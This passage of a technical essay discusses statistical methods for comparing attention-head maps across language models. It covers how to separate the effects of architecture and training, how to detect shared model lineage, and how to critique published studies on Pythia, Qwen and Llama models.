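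### Comparing distributions

Sorting the heads of a layer by their value keeps the spread and discards only the numbering. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one list would have to move, on average, to become the other list. For two layers with H heads each, it is

$$W = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\left|a_{(k)} - b_{(k)}\right|$$

where a_{(k)} and b_{(k)} are the k-th smallest values in the two layers. In the invented example, the distance is zero in both layers. By contrast, a layer with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 is at a distance of 0.4 from one where all four are 0.5, even though their averages are equal. If the layers have different numbers of heads, one can compare their percentiles instead.

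The distance also grows when entropy is higher throughout one layer than the other. To compare only the spread of entropies within each layer, a researcher has to subtract each layer's average first. The larger problem is that entropy doesn't measure which tokens a head attends to, so two layers can have a distance of zero even if their heads attend to different tokens.

### Best-match scores

To find out whether two models contain heads that attend to the same places, a researcher can compare whole attention matrices and search for partners. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, do this for repeated training runs of the same architecture. They give both models the same texts and compute the cosine similarity between the attention matrices of each pair of heads in the same layer. The best-match score of head i in model A is

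$$s_i = \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\left(A_i(p),\,B_j(p)\right)$$

where P is the set of texts, A_i(p) is the attention matrix of head i on text p written out as one long list, and B_j(p) is the same for head j in model B. The average over texts comes before the maximum, so a head must keep one partner for all the texts. Bali and colleagues then average the score over all the other runs.

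The score doesn't depend on how heads are numbered, and it reflects where heads attend, not only how concentrated their attention is. But the matrices must be the same size and refer to the same tokens, so models with different tokenizers need an extra step to align their texts. Several heads in A can also match the same head in B. If one head in B resembled every head in A, all of A's scores would be high, even if the rest of B's heads were quite different.

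The score also rises with the number of candidates. If the similarities between a head and unrelated heads are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the highest of k such similarities averages k/(k + 1).

| Candidates | Expected best match by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.97 |

When each head is matched to the most similar head in another model, adding candidates can raise the similarity score but never lower it. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, the scores rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates. The high similarity between two Qwen2 models reported in *SmallKV* may also be partly due to choosing the most similar head.

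Chance similarity can be high even when there is only one candidate head, because every causal attention matrix begins with the same row and many heads attend heavily to the same token, called a sink. For example, a head that always attends to the first token and one that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.78 on a text of three tokens, 0.68 on five tokens and 0.30 on 50. This decline with length may explain part of the drop in stability that Bali and colleagues found with longer prompts.

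A best-match score needs a baseline that uses the same texts and the same number of candidates. One option is to search for matches in a distant layer of the other model, but this baseline may be too easy to beat, since heads at different depths tend to differ anyway. A stricter baseline is each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer of the same model, which gives one candidate fewer. If a head resembles one of those heads as much as it resembles its match in the other model, we learn little about that particular head from the match. Bali and colleagues measure something close to this stricter baseline, the average similarity between a head and the rest of its layer.

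### One-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment pairs the heads in a layer of one model with those in a layer of the other so that no two heads share a partner and the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible one.

Suppose head 1 of model A has a similarity of 0.95 with head 1 of model B and 0.90 with head 2 of B, while head 2 of A has similarities of 0.93 and 0.40 with the same two heads. If each head of A is matched to the most similar head of B, both are matched to head 1, and the average similarity is 0.94. The best one-to-one assignment pairs head 1 of A with head 2 of B and head 2 of A with head 1 of B, which lowers the average to 0.915.

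If the models have different numbers of heads, the method leaves some without a partner. It also gives unusual heads a partner even if no head in the other model resembles them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that a model can also divide the work of one head among several without changing the layer's output. If one model has a single head for a task and the other has two that share it, one of the two will get a poor partner. With grouped-query attention, the pairing should also keep groups together, as Verma and colleagues do by pairing key-value heads. Otherwise the matching may put heads in an order the model couldn't have.

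Li and Shen pair heads by their weights. This requires no texts, but the models must have compatible dimensions. Even the best pairing an algorithm finds this way can leave two models poorly matched. Li and Shen mixed the weights of two independently trained models in varying proportions and recorded how far the prediction error rose above the average of the two. For Pythia-410M, the largest rise was 4.99 without matching and 5.65 after matching the weights. Their procedure also aligned other parts of the network, so the poor match may not be due to the heads.

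The algorithm chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, so the average similarity needs a baseline here too. The pairing can also show whether matched heads have the same number in both models. If heads were paired at random within each layer, one pair per layer would have matching numbers on average, regardless of the number of heads. For two models with 28 layers of 16 heads, that is about 28 of the 448 pairs.

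### Shuffling heads within layers

A shuffling test can check agreement by head number without any matching, provided the two models have the same layout. The researcher computes the correlation between the two models within each layer and averages it over the layers. The next step is to shuffle the heads of one model within each layer and compute the average again, many times over. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of test for feed-forward units and other parts of the network. With T shuffles, and leaving aside their random treatment of ties, the p-value is

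$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with at least the observed agreement}}{T + 1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and with 999 it is 0.001. The invented example is small enough to check every order. The two layers have 576 possible combinations of orders, and 564 of them agree with B at least as well as A's actual order does. The test therefore gives no evidence that heads with the same number match, even though the correlation over the grid is 0.99.

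With grouped-query attention, the researcher should shuffle whole groups and then the heads inside each group. Heads that share keys may have similar measured values, and shuffling all heads freely would separate them. In the extreme case where the two heads in each group have identical values, a layer of 16 heads contains only eight separate values. The correlation between unrelated layers then has a standard deviation of 0.38, but free shuffling would give 0.26, which would make chance agreement look more significant than it is.

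A small p-value means that heads with the same number tend to have similar activity patterns in both models. In ordinary transformers, the configuration alone would not explain this match, which suggests shared starting weights or lineage. If the p-value is large, the models may still share a layer profile or a spread within layers, since every shuffle preserves both.

Maiorca and colleagues shuffled each model's heads before sorting them into depth bins, and the agreement between models fell to about zero. Shuffling within layers would have left the bins almost unchanged, so their shuffle must have moved heads between layers. Their control therefore tests for agreement by depth, and two models could pass it without any agreement between heads with the same number.

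## Choosing pairs of models that separate architecture from training

Models in one family usually share both architecture and training data, so similar activity patterns in their attention heads could come from either. Separating the two requires pairs of models that share one but not the other.

### The two-by-two design

The table below sorts pairs by whether the two models have the same configuration and the same training. "Training" here covers the data, tokenizer and recipe, but not the seed.

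| | Same training | Different training |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | Only the seed differs. The score shows how similar two models get when only chance separates them. | A lower score than for repeated runs points to training. |
| Different configuration | A lower score than for repeated runs points to configuration. | Both differ. The score shows how similar largely unrelated models are. |

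Suppose a researcher measures one pair of each kind and gets these invented scores:

| | Same training | Different training |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Different configuration | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Changing the configuration lowers the score by 0.10 when the training stays the same and by 0.05 when the training also changes, an average of 0.075. Changing the training lowers the score by 0.40 when the configuration stays the same and by 0.35 when the configuration also changes, an average of 0.375. In this example, the average effect of training is five times that of configuration.

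The two averages always add up to the difference between the top-left and bottom-right scores, which is 0.45 here. A study that measures only repeated runs and unrelated models therefore gives the total, but not how much of it comes from configuration and how much from training. If the 0.50 and the 0.80 were swapped, the total would still be 0.45, but the effect of configuration would be 0.375 and the effect of training would be 0.075.

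The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, which may only reflect that a score has less room to fall once it is low. A large interaction changes the conclusion. If repeated runs scored 0.90 and every other pair scored 0.30, both average effects would be 0.30 and the interaction would be 0.60. Two models would then be similar only if they shared both architecture and training, so the equal averages would not mean that each factor accounts for half of the similarity.

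The calculation assumes that "different configuration" means the same change in both columns. If the models with the same training differ only in width, but those with different training also differ in number of layers, the difference in layers may cause part of the apparent training effect.

The scores also have to be comparable. Models with the same training share a tokenizer, but models from different developers usually don't, and a difference in tokenizer alone can lower a score. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) corrected for this in *TokenPrint*, which compared the most likely next tokens of 32 models. They estimated the overlap expected by chance by comparing one model's predictions for a prompt with another model's predictions for a different prompt. This chance overlap averaged 0.089 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for the rest, and they subtracted it from each pair's score.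 Comparisons of attention heads need a separate baseline for each kind of pair for the same reason.

### Public models for each cell

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful public suite for this purpose. Its models come in eight sizes, all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text, in the same order and with the same batch size. The original suite has only one run per size, so researchers can't use it to measure how much chance matters.

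Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, filled this gap with nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds change the starting weights, the data order and the training sequences themselves, because the training program shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences. Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusual accuracy. Anyone using the 410M runs should therefore report results with and without these two.

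Other sets of repeated runs are less convenient. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 runs of BERT, whose tokens can also attend to later tokens, ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes, and ten runs of Llama-2-7B with no public checkpoints.

To compare different configurations under the same training, researchers can use two pairs of Pythia models that match in layers and heads but differ in width. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers of 16 heads, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers of 32 heads, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. The Qwen3 pairs also have matching layouts, but Pythia's training data are public.

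These pairs, like all others in the Pythia suite, differ in more than width. Each Pythia model divides its width among its heads, so the head dimension rises from 64 to 128 in the smaller pair and from 80 to 128 in the larger. Biderman and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from 0.0003 to 0.0002 in the smaller pair and from 0.00016 to 0.00012 in the larger. Some Pythia models, such as 410M and 1.0B, share a learning rate but differ in their numbers of layers and heads as well as in width.

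To study depth, one can compare the 1.0B and 1.4B models, which both have a width of 2,048. The 1.0B model has 16 layers of 8 heads, and the 1.4B model has 24 layers of 16 heads. Their maps have different shapes, so the comparison needs relative-depth bins or a similar method.

In other families, it is harder to verify that two models had the same training. Wu and colleagues measured how much the tokens predicted from a layer three-quarters of the way through a model overlap with the model's final predictions. In Qwen3, the overlap fell from 0.39 in the 0.6B model to 0.01 in the 32B model. In Pythia, it barely changed, at 0.45, 0.47 and 0.44 in the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models. They conclude that size alone doesn't explain the fall in Qwen3, and that something about how developers train larger models probably contributes. This evidence is only suggestive, because Qwen3 and Pythia also differ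 in architecture, but it is a reason not to assume that two sizes from one family had the same training.

Zhu and colleagues provide a good starting list of models that share a configuration but were trained differently. Of their 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, six are base models trained from scratch, including Meta's LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, and OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber from other developers. Tests for shared weights between Llama-2-7B and each of the other three gave p-values from 0.25 to 0.98, so nothing suggested a common origin. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-70B are a larger pair of this kind, with a p-value of 0.57. Models trained separately can still learn from related data. For example, OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA, so comparing the two may understate how much training matters.

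Two models described as equivalent can still differ in architecture. Biderman and colleagues list Meta's OPT-1.3B as an equivalent of Pythia-1.4B, but Pythia uses rotary embeddings, while OPT learns a vector for each position. Pythia also computes attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, while OPT computes them one after the other. Comparing the models' configuration files number by number and then checking the attention mechanism is safer than relying on the label.

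Pythia can also fill all four cells with pairs that all include the same model. Biderman and colleagues trained a second copy of the suite on the same collection of text with near-duplicate documents removed. This left 207 billion tokens, which the models saw about one and a half times. The four pairs match Pythia-410M with another 410M run, Pythia-1.4B, the deduplicated 410M model and the deduplicated 1.4B model. Removing duplicates changes the training only slightly, so a weak effect here would not show that training matters little in general.

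Wu and colleagues warn that models of the same size in the two suites may share a seed and so start from the same weights. Comparing the deduplicated 410M model with one of the nine newer 410M runs should avoid this.

They used the two suites for a similar design, varying data order and model size and measuring the overlap in predicted tokens. Pairs of models of different sizes scored 0.463 when both had seen the data in the same order and 0.462 when they had not. Pairs of the same size that had seen the data in different orders scored 0.51. Order had no detectable effect. Matching sizes added about 0.05, though shared seeds might account for some of that. The design had no pairs with both the same size and the same order, so it can't show whether the two factors interact.

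Pairs of models that differ in both architecture and training are easy to find, but their results are easy to overinterpret. For example, in *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia, which uses ordinary attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. Venkatesh switched off heads one after another until a model lost 80% of its performance on a task. For recalling facts, this took 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For continuing repeated sequences, it took 22 heads in Pythia and six in Qwen. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention as the simplest explanation.

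But Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in data, tokenizer, training recipe, and numbers of layers and heads. The factual prompts were questions for Qwen2.5 and sentences to complete for Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't fully separate architecture from training, and that doing so would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

The table lists the most useful pairs for comparing head maps.

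| Configuration | Training | Models | Layers × heads | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Ten runs of Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 | Two unusual runs |
| Different width | Same | Pythia-410M and 1.4B | 24 × 16 in both | Head dimension and learning rate differ |
| Different width | Same | Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B | 32 × 32 in both | Head dimension and learning rate differ |
| Different depth | Same | Pythia-1.0B and 1.4B | 16 × 8 and 24 × 16 | Heads per layer and learning rate also differ |
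| Same | Slightly different | Pythia-410M and its deduplicated version | 24 × 16 in both | Possibly a shared seed |
| Same | Different | LLaMA-7B, Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber | 32 × 32 in all | Some training data may overlap |
| Different | Different | Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 × 16 and 28 × 12 | Attention mechanism also differs |

### Hidden lineage

Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling it, so the two models may be similar because of copied weights. This makes them a flawed pair for "different configuration, same training", even though they differ in size and come from the same developer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found similar distributions of head scores across their Llama models and suggest that the pruning and distillation may explain the similarity better than shared data does.

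Zhu and colleagues document several cases of this kind.

| Model | Source of its weights | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned, then distilled |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B and 2.7B | Llama-2-7B | Pruned |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned |
| StripedHyena-Nous-7B | Mistral-7B | Some layers copied |
| Miqu-70B | Llama-2-70B | Derived from the whole model |
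| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned |

A model's developer and name don't reliably show where its weights came from. Miqu-70B is a leaked Mistral model, but its weights descend from a Meta model. Vicuna-7B v1.5 descends from Llama-2-7B, but v1.1 does not. The same problem arises when a large model is built from a small one's weights.

The resulting error depends on where the pair goes in the two-by-two table. A pruned model and its source have different shapes but their maps still agree, which makes configuration seem to matter little. Miqu-70B and Llama-2-70B could make training seem to matter little, because they have the same configuration and apparently different developers. In the invented example, suppose the researcher unknowingly uses a pair like this for "same configuration, different training" and gets 0.88 instead of 0.50. The average effect of training then falls from 0.375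 to 0.185 and that of configuration rises from 0.075 to 0.265, so this one pair reverses the conclusion.

The similarity score alone isn't enough to detect the problem. In the token comparison by Wu and colleagues, three fine-tuned models had an average overlap of 0.39 with the models they came from, while Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, averaged 0.48.

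Testing the weights is more informative. To compare models of different shapes, Zhu and colleagues use two of the matrices in each feed-forward step, both of which have one row per unit. They match the two models' units twice, using the outputs of a different matrix each time. The two matchings should be independent if the models are unrelated, but they largely agree if weights were copied. Across 141 unrelated pairs, the test's p-values were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, and for every related pair among the 21 models the p-value was almost zero. The same test shows that the feed-forward units Meta kept for Llama-3.2-3B came from throughout the corresponding layers of the 8B model. In the first layer, Meta kept 8,192 of 14,336 units.

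A pair of models connected by distillation doesn't belong under "different training", even if the two share no weights. A weight test would correctly show that the student model's weights are independent, but its training data includes the teacher's outputs. Wu and colleagues measured how often models gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.1-8B matched it on 69% of prompts, and a version fine-tuned on the outputs of the related DeepSeek-R1 matched it on 79%.

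### Counting models instead of pairs

Maiorca and colleagues compared 67 models with one another, which gives 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs. Each model appears in 66 of them, so if one model has unusual attention because of a problem in its training, all 66 of its scores fall. Those low scores are evidence about only one unusual model.

A simple way to describe this is to write the score of models i and j as

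$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, a_i and a_j are the amounts by which each model tends to raise or lower its scores, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If these terms are independent, the average over all pairs of n models has the variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

where σ_a and σ_e are the standard deviations of the model and pair terms. The number of pairs reduces only the second part. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.05. With 67 models, the average has a standard error of about 0.012. Treating the 2,211 pairs as independent would give 0.0018, almost seven times too small. In this example, the 2,211 pairs are worth about 50 independent ones.

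The same problem arises in comparisons of human languages. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), which compares them in pairs, includes a term for each language's repeated contribution. It also points out that resampling the pairs does not remove the dependence between pairs that share a language.

Maiorca and colleagues report that two models' profiles of which tokens receive attention have an average correlation of 0.761, with a 95% interval from 0.756 to 0.766. They obtained the interval by resampling documents, so it indicates how much the average would change if the same 67 models read other documents. A different set of models could change the average more.

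One can estimate that uncertainty by resampling the models. Each repetition draws 67 models at random from the 67, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and averages the scores of all pairs among them. Pairs of a model with itself have to be left out because their perfect similarity would inflate the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an approximate interval. In a two-by-two design, the effects and the interaction should also be recalculated in each repetition to give each its own interval.

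Resampling should keep related models together, because drawing a base model and its fine-tuned versions separately would count much the same evidence several times. The 21 Llama-7B models in the study by Zhu and colleagues, for example, form only six lineages. The 67 models come from 38 families, and 17 of their 2,211 pairs consist of a base model and a model derived from it. Drawing whole families is more cautious than drawing whole lineages, because it also accounts for shared data and recipes.

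Which models are paired can matter a lot. Among the 496 pairs formed by the 32 models Wu and colleagues studied, a pair from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups 86% of the time. This figure ranged from 84% to 88% when they left out one model at a time, and from 82% to 90% when they left out one lineage group at a time. They also shuffled the group labels among the models 10,000 times, which moves all of a model's pairs together, and found that the observed gap between the two kinds of pair was far outside the range expected by chance.

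No resampling method can make up for having very few independent models. The six base models with the Llama-7B architecture form 15 pairs, but at most three of those pairs can be chosen without reusing a model. The ten runs of Pythia-410M form 45 pairs, but all the runs use one training recipe. More seeds would give a more precise estimate of how much chance matters under that recipe, but testing whether the estimate holds elsewhere would require a second suite, trained by other people on other data.

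## Same layers and heads, different width: the Qwen3 models

The claim that architecture sets the activity patterns of attention heads rests on three small base models. Chen and colleagues measured the attention entropy of every head in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using the last row of each attention matrix.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Cells in the map | Width | Feed-forward size |
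|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 16 | 448 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | 448 | 2,048 | 6,144 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |

### The maps and the inference from them

Five of the 11 tasks use short texts: three sets of mathematics problems, the MMLU exam questions and a set of programming exercises. In the other six, the model has to find facts hidden in long documents or answer questions about the documents. Each cell of a map holds one head's average over all the tasks.

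Chen and colleagues call the two Qwen3 maps "strikingly similar" and the Llama map different. The Qwen3 models differ in width and feed-forward size but have the same numbers of layers and heads, so the researchers infer that the pattern depends closely on the configuration.

Doubling both the width and the feed-forward size seems to leave the map looking broadly the same, so these two numbers probably have little effect on it, at least in models this small. But the comparison can't show that the maps are alike because of the layer and head counts, since the two models have much else in common.

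### The layer profile

Entropy, averaged over the heads in each layer, follows a similar curve in all three models. It drops sharply in the first layers, rises slowly through the middle, declines again, and then rises and falls once more near the end. Chen and colleagues describe this pattern as three phases and found it on all 11 tasks.

The configuration is a less likely explanation for this finding than for the maps. Llama-3.2-1B has 12 fewer layers than the Qwen3 models and twice as many heads per layer, and a different developer trained it on different data. If its profile has the same shape, that shape doesn't require Qwen's layer and head counts or Qwen's training. The cause would have to be something all three models share, such as causal attention in a stack of layers, or learning to predict the next token of ordinary text.

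The evidence for a common shape is again visual. The described shape has five stretches (fall, rise, fall, rise, fall), so in a 16-layer model each covers about three layers, and one or two unusual layers could create or hide a stretch. Correlating the profiles at equal relative depth would be more informative. The steep drop at the start could produce a high correlation by itself, so a second calculation should leave out the first few layers.

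### How the pattern develops during training

Chen and colleagues also trained a 573M model from scratch and tracked its entropy. The model uses the Llama design with ordinary attention, and has 16 layers of 16 heads each and a width of 1,024. They trained it for 5,035 steps on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a collection of cleaned web text.

At the start of training, weights are usually small, so the attention scores are close to zero and the softmax gives every token nearly the same weight. Every head then has an entropy near 1, and the head map is blank until training produces a pattern. Chen and colleagues ran each of their experiments only once, so we can't tell from their results whether training the same configuration again would produce the same pattern.

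Entropy fell early in training, except in the first layer, where all 16 heads stayed near 1 for the whole run. The order of the layers from highest to lowest entropy hardly changed. Chen and colleagues recorded entropy every 250 steps, or about every billion tokens, so the layer order seems to settle very early.

The variance among heads in the same layer rose sharply and then gradually declined in deep layers, but grew steadily in shallow ones. Chen and colleagues take high variance to mean that heads have acquired different roles, and conclude that deep layers differentiate first.

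The changes in variance may partly follow from the changes in the mean. If values between 0 and 1 have a mean of m, their variance can't exceed m(1 − m). A layer with a mean entropy of 0.95 can have a variance of at most 0.048. At a mean of 0.5 the limit is 0.25, and at 0.1 it is 0.09. So if a layer's mean falls quickly from near 1 towards 0, its variance could rise and then fall just because the limit does. Dividing each variance by its limit would help show whether the heads of deep layers really diverge earlier.

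The first layer of the 573M model also differs from that of Qwen3-0.6B. Chen and colleagues looked for heads in the Qwen3 model whose entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks, and found three among the 16 in the first layer. The other 13 must have dropped to 0.5 or below on at least one task, so the whole layer was not near 1 on every task. The two models differ in design, and Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 1,800 times as much text, so either could explain the difference. Still, the difference suggests that the first row of a head map is not a fixed property of transformers.

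### Using entropy to choose heads

Chen and colleagues studied entropy to design a training method, the Sparse Growing Transformer. The method runs a few heads again on their own layer's output, which adds computation but no weights. After the first 250 steps, the training program regularly ranks the layers by mean entropy. It starts with a deep layer, repeats the two heads with the highest entropy there, and later extends the repetition to shallower layers. It leaves out the first layer because the heads there had not differentiated in the 573M run.

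At 573M parameters, the best version averaged 36.4 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 35.4 for the ordinary model, and needed 1.8% more computation. Repeating whole layers gave 35.8 and needed 16% more computation. These gains are small for single runs. The choice of high-entropy heads seems to account for only some of the benefit. In a separate test on the second layer, repeating the two highest-entropy heads reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.97 to 23.45, while repeating the two lowest-entropy heads reduced it to 23.50. The gap was wider in the last layer, where perplexity was 23.50 with the highest-entropy heads repeated and 23.80 with the lowest.

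None of this requires architecture to determine which heads have high entropy. The program measures entropy in every run and uses the results to pick its heads, so it would work just as well if different heads had high entropy in the next run.

Removing four high-entropy heads from Qwen3-0.6B cut its GSM8K score from 32 to 7, but this experiment also has a problem with its controls. Three of the four heads are in the first layer, while the four random sets used as controls contain only one first-layer head between them. The fourth, head 6 in the second layer, also appears in one of the random sets, and removing that set left the score at 32. Removing three heads from the first layer might do the damage whatever their entropy. A fair control would remove three other heads from the same layer.

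### What else the two Qwen3 models share

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 8 key-value heads per layer for both the 0.6B and the 1.7B model. Each model uses a single table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them. The report doesn't list the head dimension, but the configuration files published with the models set it to 128 in both. The queries, keys and values therefore match in number and length across the two models, and only the token vectors they are computed from differ in length. This makes the pair a cleaner test of width than the Pythia pairs, in which the head dimension also changes.

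The training was also largely the same. Each model was trained first on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and finally on hundreds of billions from long documents. Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of these tokens, so both models learned partly from the same earlier models. However, the Qwen Team chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model.

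Distillation is an unlikely explanation here, because the Qwen Team describes distilling its larger models into its smaller ones only after pretraining, and Chen and colleagues used the base versions. The team also doesn't mention pruning or copying weights between sizes in its account of pretraining, though testing the weights as Zhu and colleagues do would give better evidence of whether the two models are independent.

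Such a test matters because nobody has published a coefficient measuring how similar the two maps are. They could look similar because of their layer profiles alone, or because of how values spread within layers. If the maps also matched head by head, shared weights would explain this better than architecture, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

A quick check would be to compare the positions of the high-entropy heads in the two models. In Qwen3-0.6B they are heads 1, 7 and 12 in the first layer and head 6 in the second. Qwen3-1.7B might also have three such heads in its first layer, each with a different set of keys and values, and one in its second layer. If so, and if the models started independently, the chance that the three first-layer heads have the same numbers in both models would be 1 in 448, and the chance for the second-layer head would be 1 in 16. The chance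 that all four match would be about 1 in 7,000.

The contrast with Llama-3.2-1B adds little because that model differs from the Qwen3 models in layout, tokenizer, training set and developer. It also doesn't normalise its queries and keys, and Meta pruned it from a larger model. Its grid has a different shape from the Qwen3 grids, so it would look different in any case. In the two-by-two design, Chen and colleagues have one pair with the same training and another in which everything differs, but no pair with the same configuration and different training.

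They did train models that could have separated layout from training.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Feed-forward size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 6,144 |
| 573M | 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 1.2B | 16 | 16 | 1,536 | 12,288 |

All three models were trained on the same amount of the same web text, with the same learning rate and batch size. The 573M and 1.2B models have matching layouts, like the two Qwen3 models, and the 275M model has a different one, like Llama. If the two larger models had similar maps and the smallest had a different one, the training data couldn't be the reason. Chen and colleagues report no comparison of the three maps. They tracked entropy through training in the 573M model and used all three sizes to test their training method.

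### Family likeness without equal layouts

*Cognitive Mirrors* covers a pair of models from each of three families. Its maps show how much each head contributes to a kind of reasoning, rather than entropy. The researchers broke 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and labelled each with one of eight functions, such as retrieval or logical reasoning. They recorded every head's output while a model answered and averaged it over five important tokens of the answer. They then trained a small classifier to recognise the function from these outputs and scored each head by its influence on the classifier, which gives each model eight maps, one per function.

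The researchers report that the maps are alike within each pair, but give no measure of similarity. The layer and head counts below come from the models' published configurations.

| Pair | Layers × heads | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and 8B | 36 × 32 in both | None known |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 28 × 24 and 32 × 32 | Meta pruned the 3B model from the 8B model |
| Yi-1.5-6B and 9B | 32 × 32 and 48 × 32 | The 9B line began as a 6B model with duplicated layers |

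Only the Qwen3 pair has equal numbers of layers and heads, so two maps of this kind can look alike without equal counts. But the two pairs with unequal counts both have a common origin, because 01.AI, the developer of Yi, built its first 9B model by repeating 16 layers of its 6B model and training the result further. Copied weights could explain their likeness, so these pairs don't show that shared data would be enough. The Qwen3 models in this study are the post-trained versions, so distillation from larger models could have made them more similar.

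For the Llama pair, the researchers ranked the heads for each function and kept those above the point where the scores level off. For mathematical calculation, this left 59 heads in the 8B model (5.8% of its heads) and 35 in the 3B model (5.2%). For inference, it left 139 (13.6%) and 98 (14.6%). The shares are roughly similar in the two models, but they don't show where the heads are.

Even where the maps looked alike, the heads did not always matter equally. The researchers suppressed the heads that scored highest for logical reasoning and counted how many answers stayed close to the originals. In Qwen3-4B, 39% of answers stayed close, compared with 75% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 22% and 20%, so the selected heads were no more important than random ones.

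### Reusing a small model's attention in a large one

The best measurements of how similar attention heads are within a model family come from *SmallKV* and *IAM*, which both match each head of a large model to the most similar head of a small one. In *SmallKV*, Zhao and colleagues compute the total attention each token receives in each head, then compare heads by the cosine similarity of these totals. On 200 Wikipedia passages, 96% of the similarities between heads of Qwen2-7B and their matches in Qwen2-0.5B were above 0.8, and 78% were above 0.9.

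Such lists are bound to have something in common, because in a causal model more tokens can attend to an early token than to a late one. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a text of 100 tokens, the fifth token receives a total of 3.10 and the fiftieth 0.71. Two otherwise unrelated heads can share this decline. Attention sinks raise the similarity further, to values such as 0.99, so Zhao and colleagues removed the first few tokens before comparing a wider range of models. The table gives their results on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with layer counts from the models' published configurations.

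| Small model | Large model | Layers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | 24 and 28 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 28 and 80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | 24 and 48 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 28 and 48 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 28 and 36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 and 32 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-7B | 16 and 28 | 0.56 |

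No pair has the same number of layers, yet all the Qwen pairs score between 0.81 and 0.86. This suggests that similarity within a family does not depend on a shared layout, at least for which tokens receive attention. The Llama pair scores much higher, which fits the two models' common origin. The texts can matter just as much, since Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-7B score 0.85 on BBH but 0.98 on MMLU.

The scores have no chance baseline, and each head of the large model is matched with the most similar of several hundred heads in the small one. One comparison in *SmallKV* avoids this problem by adding up the attention over all heads, so no matching is needed. In that comparison, Qwen2-7B has a similarity of 0.96 with Qwen2-0.5B and 0.69 with a small Llama 3 model. The search for matching heads therefore can't fully explain the gap between families, although the difference in tokenizers may still contribute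 to it.

In *IAM*, Zhao and colleagues compare whole attention matrices. The similarity between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B is 0.954, even though the first has 28 layers of 28 heads and the second has 80 layers of 64. But a high average doesn't mean that the large model repeats the small model's heads in the same proportions. When the researchers matched the 5,120 heads of Qwen2-72B to those of Qwen2-0.5B, one small-model head was the usual match for more than 1,200 of them. An even division would have given each small-model head about 14 or 15. Much of the similarity may therefore come from a simple pattern that many heads share.

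The first forty heads of Qwen2-0.5B, roughly its first three layers, were hardly ever chosen. The first two layers of Qwen2-72B were also less similar to Qwen2-7B than the layers just after them were. Similarity within the Qwen2 family thus seems weakest near the input. Chen and colleagues found the high-entropy heads of Qwen3-0.6B near the input too, so those heads may be a poor choice for predicting one model's map from another's.

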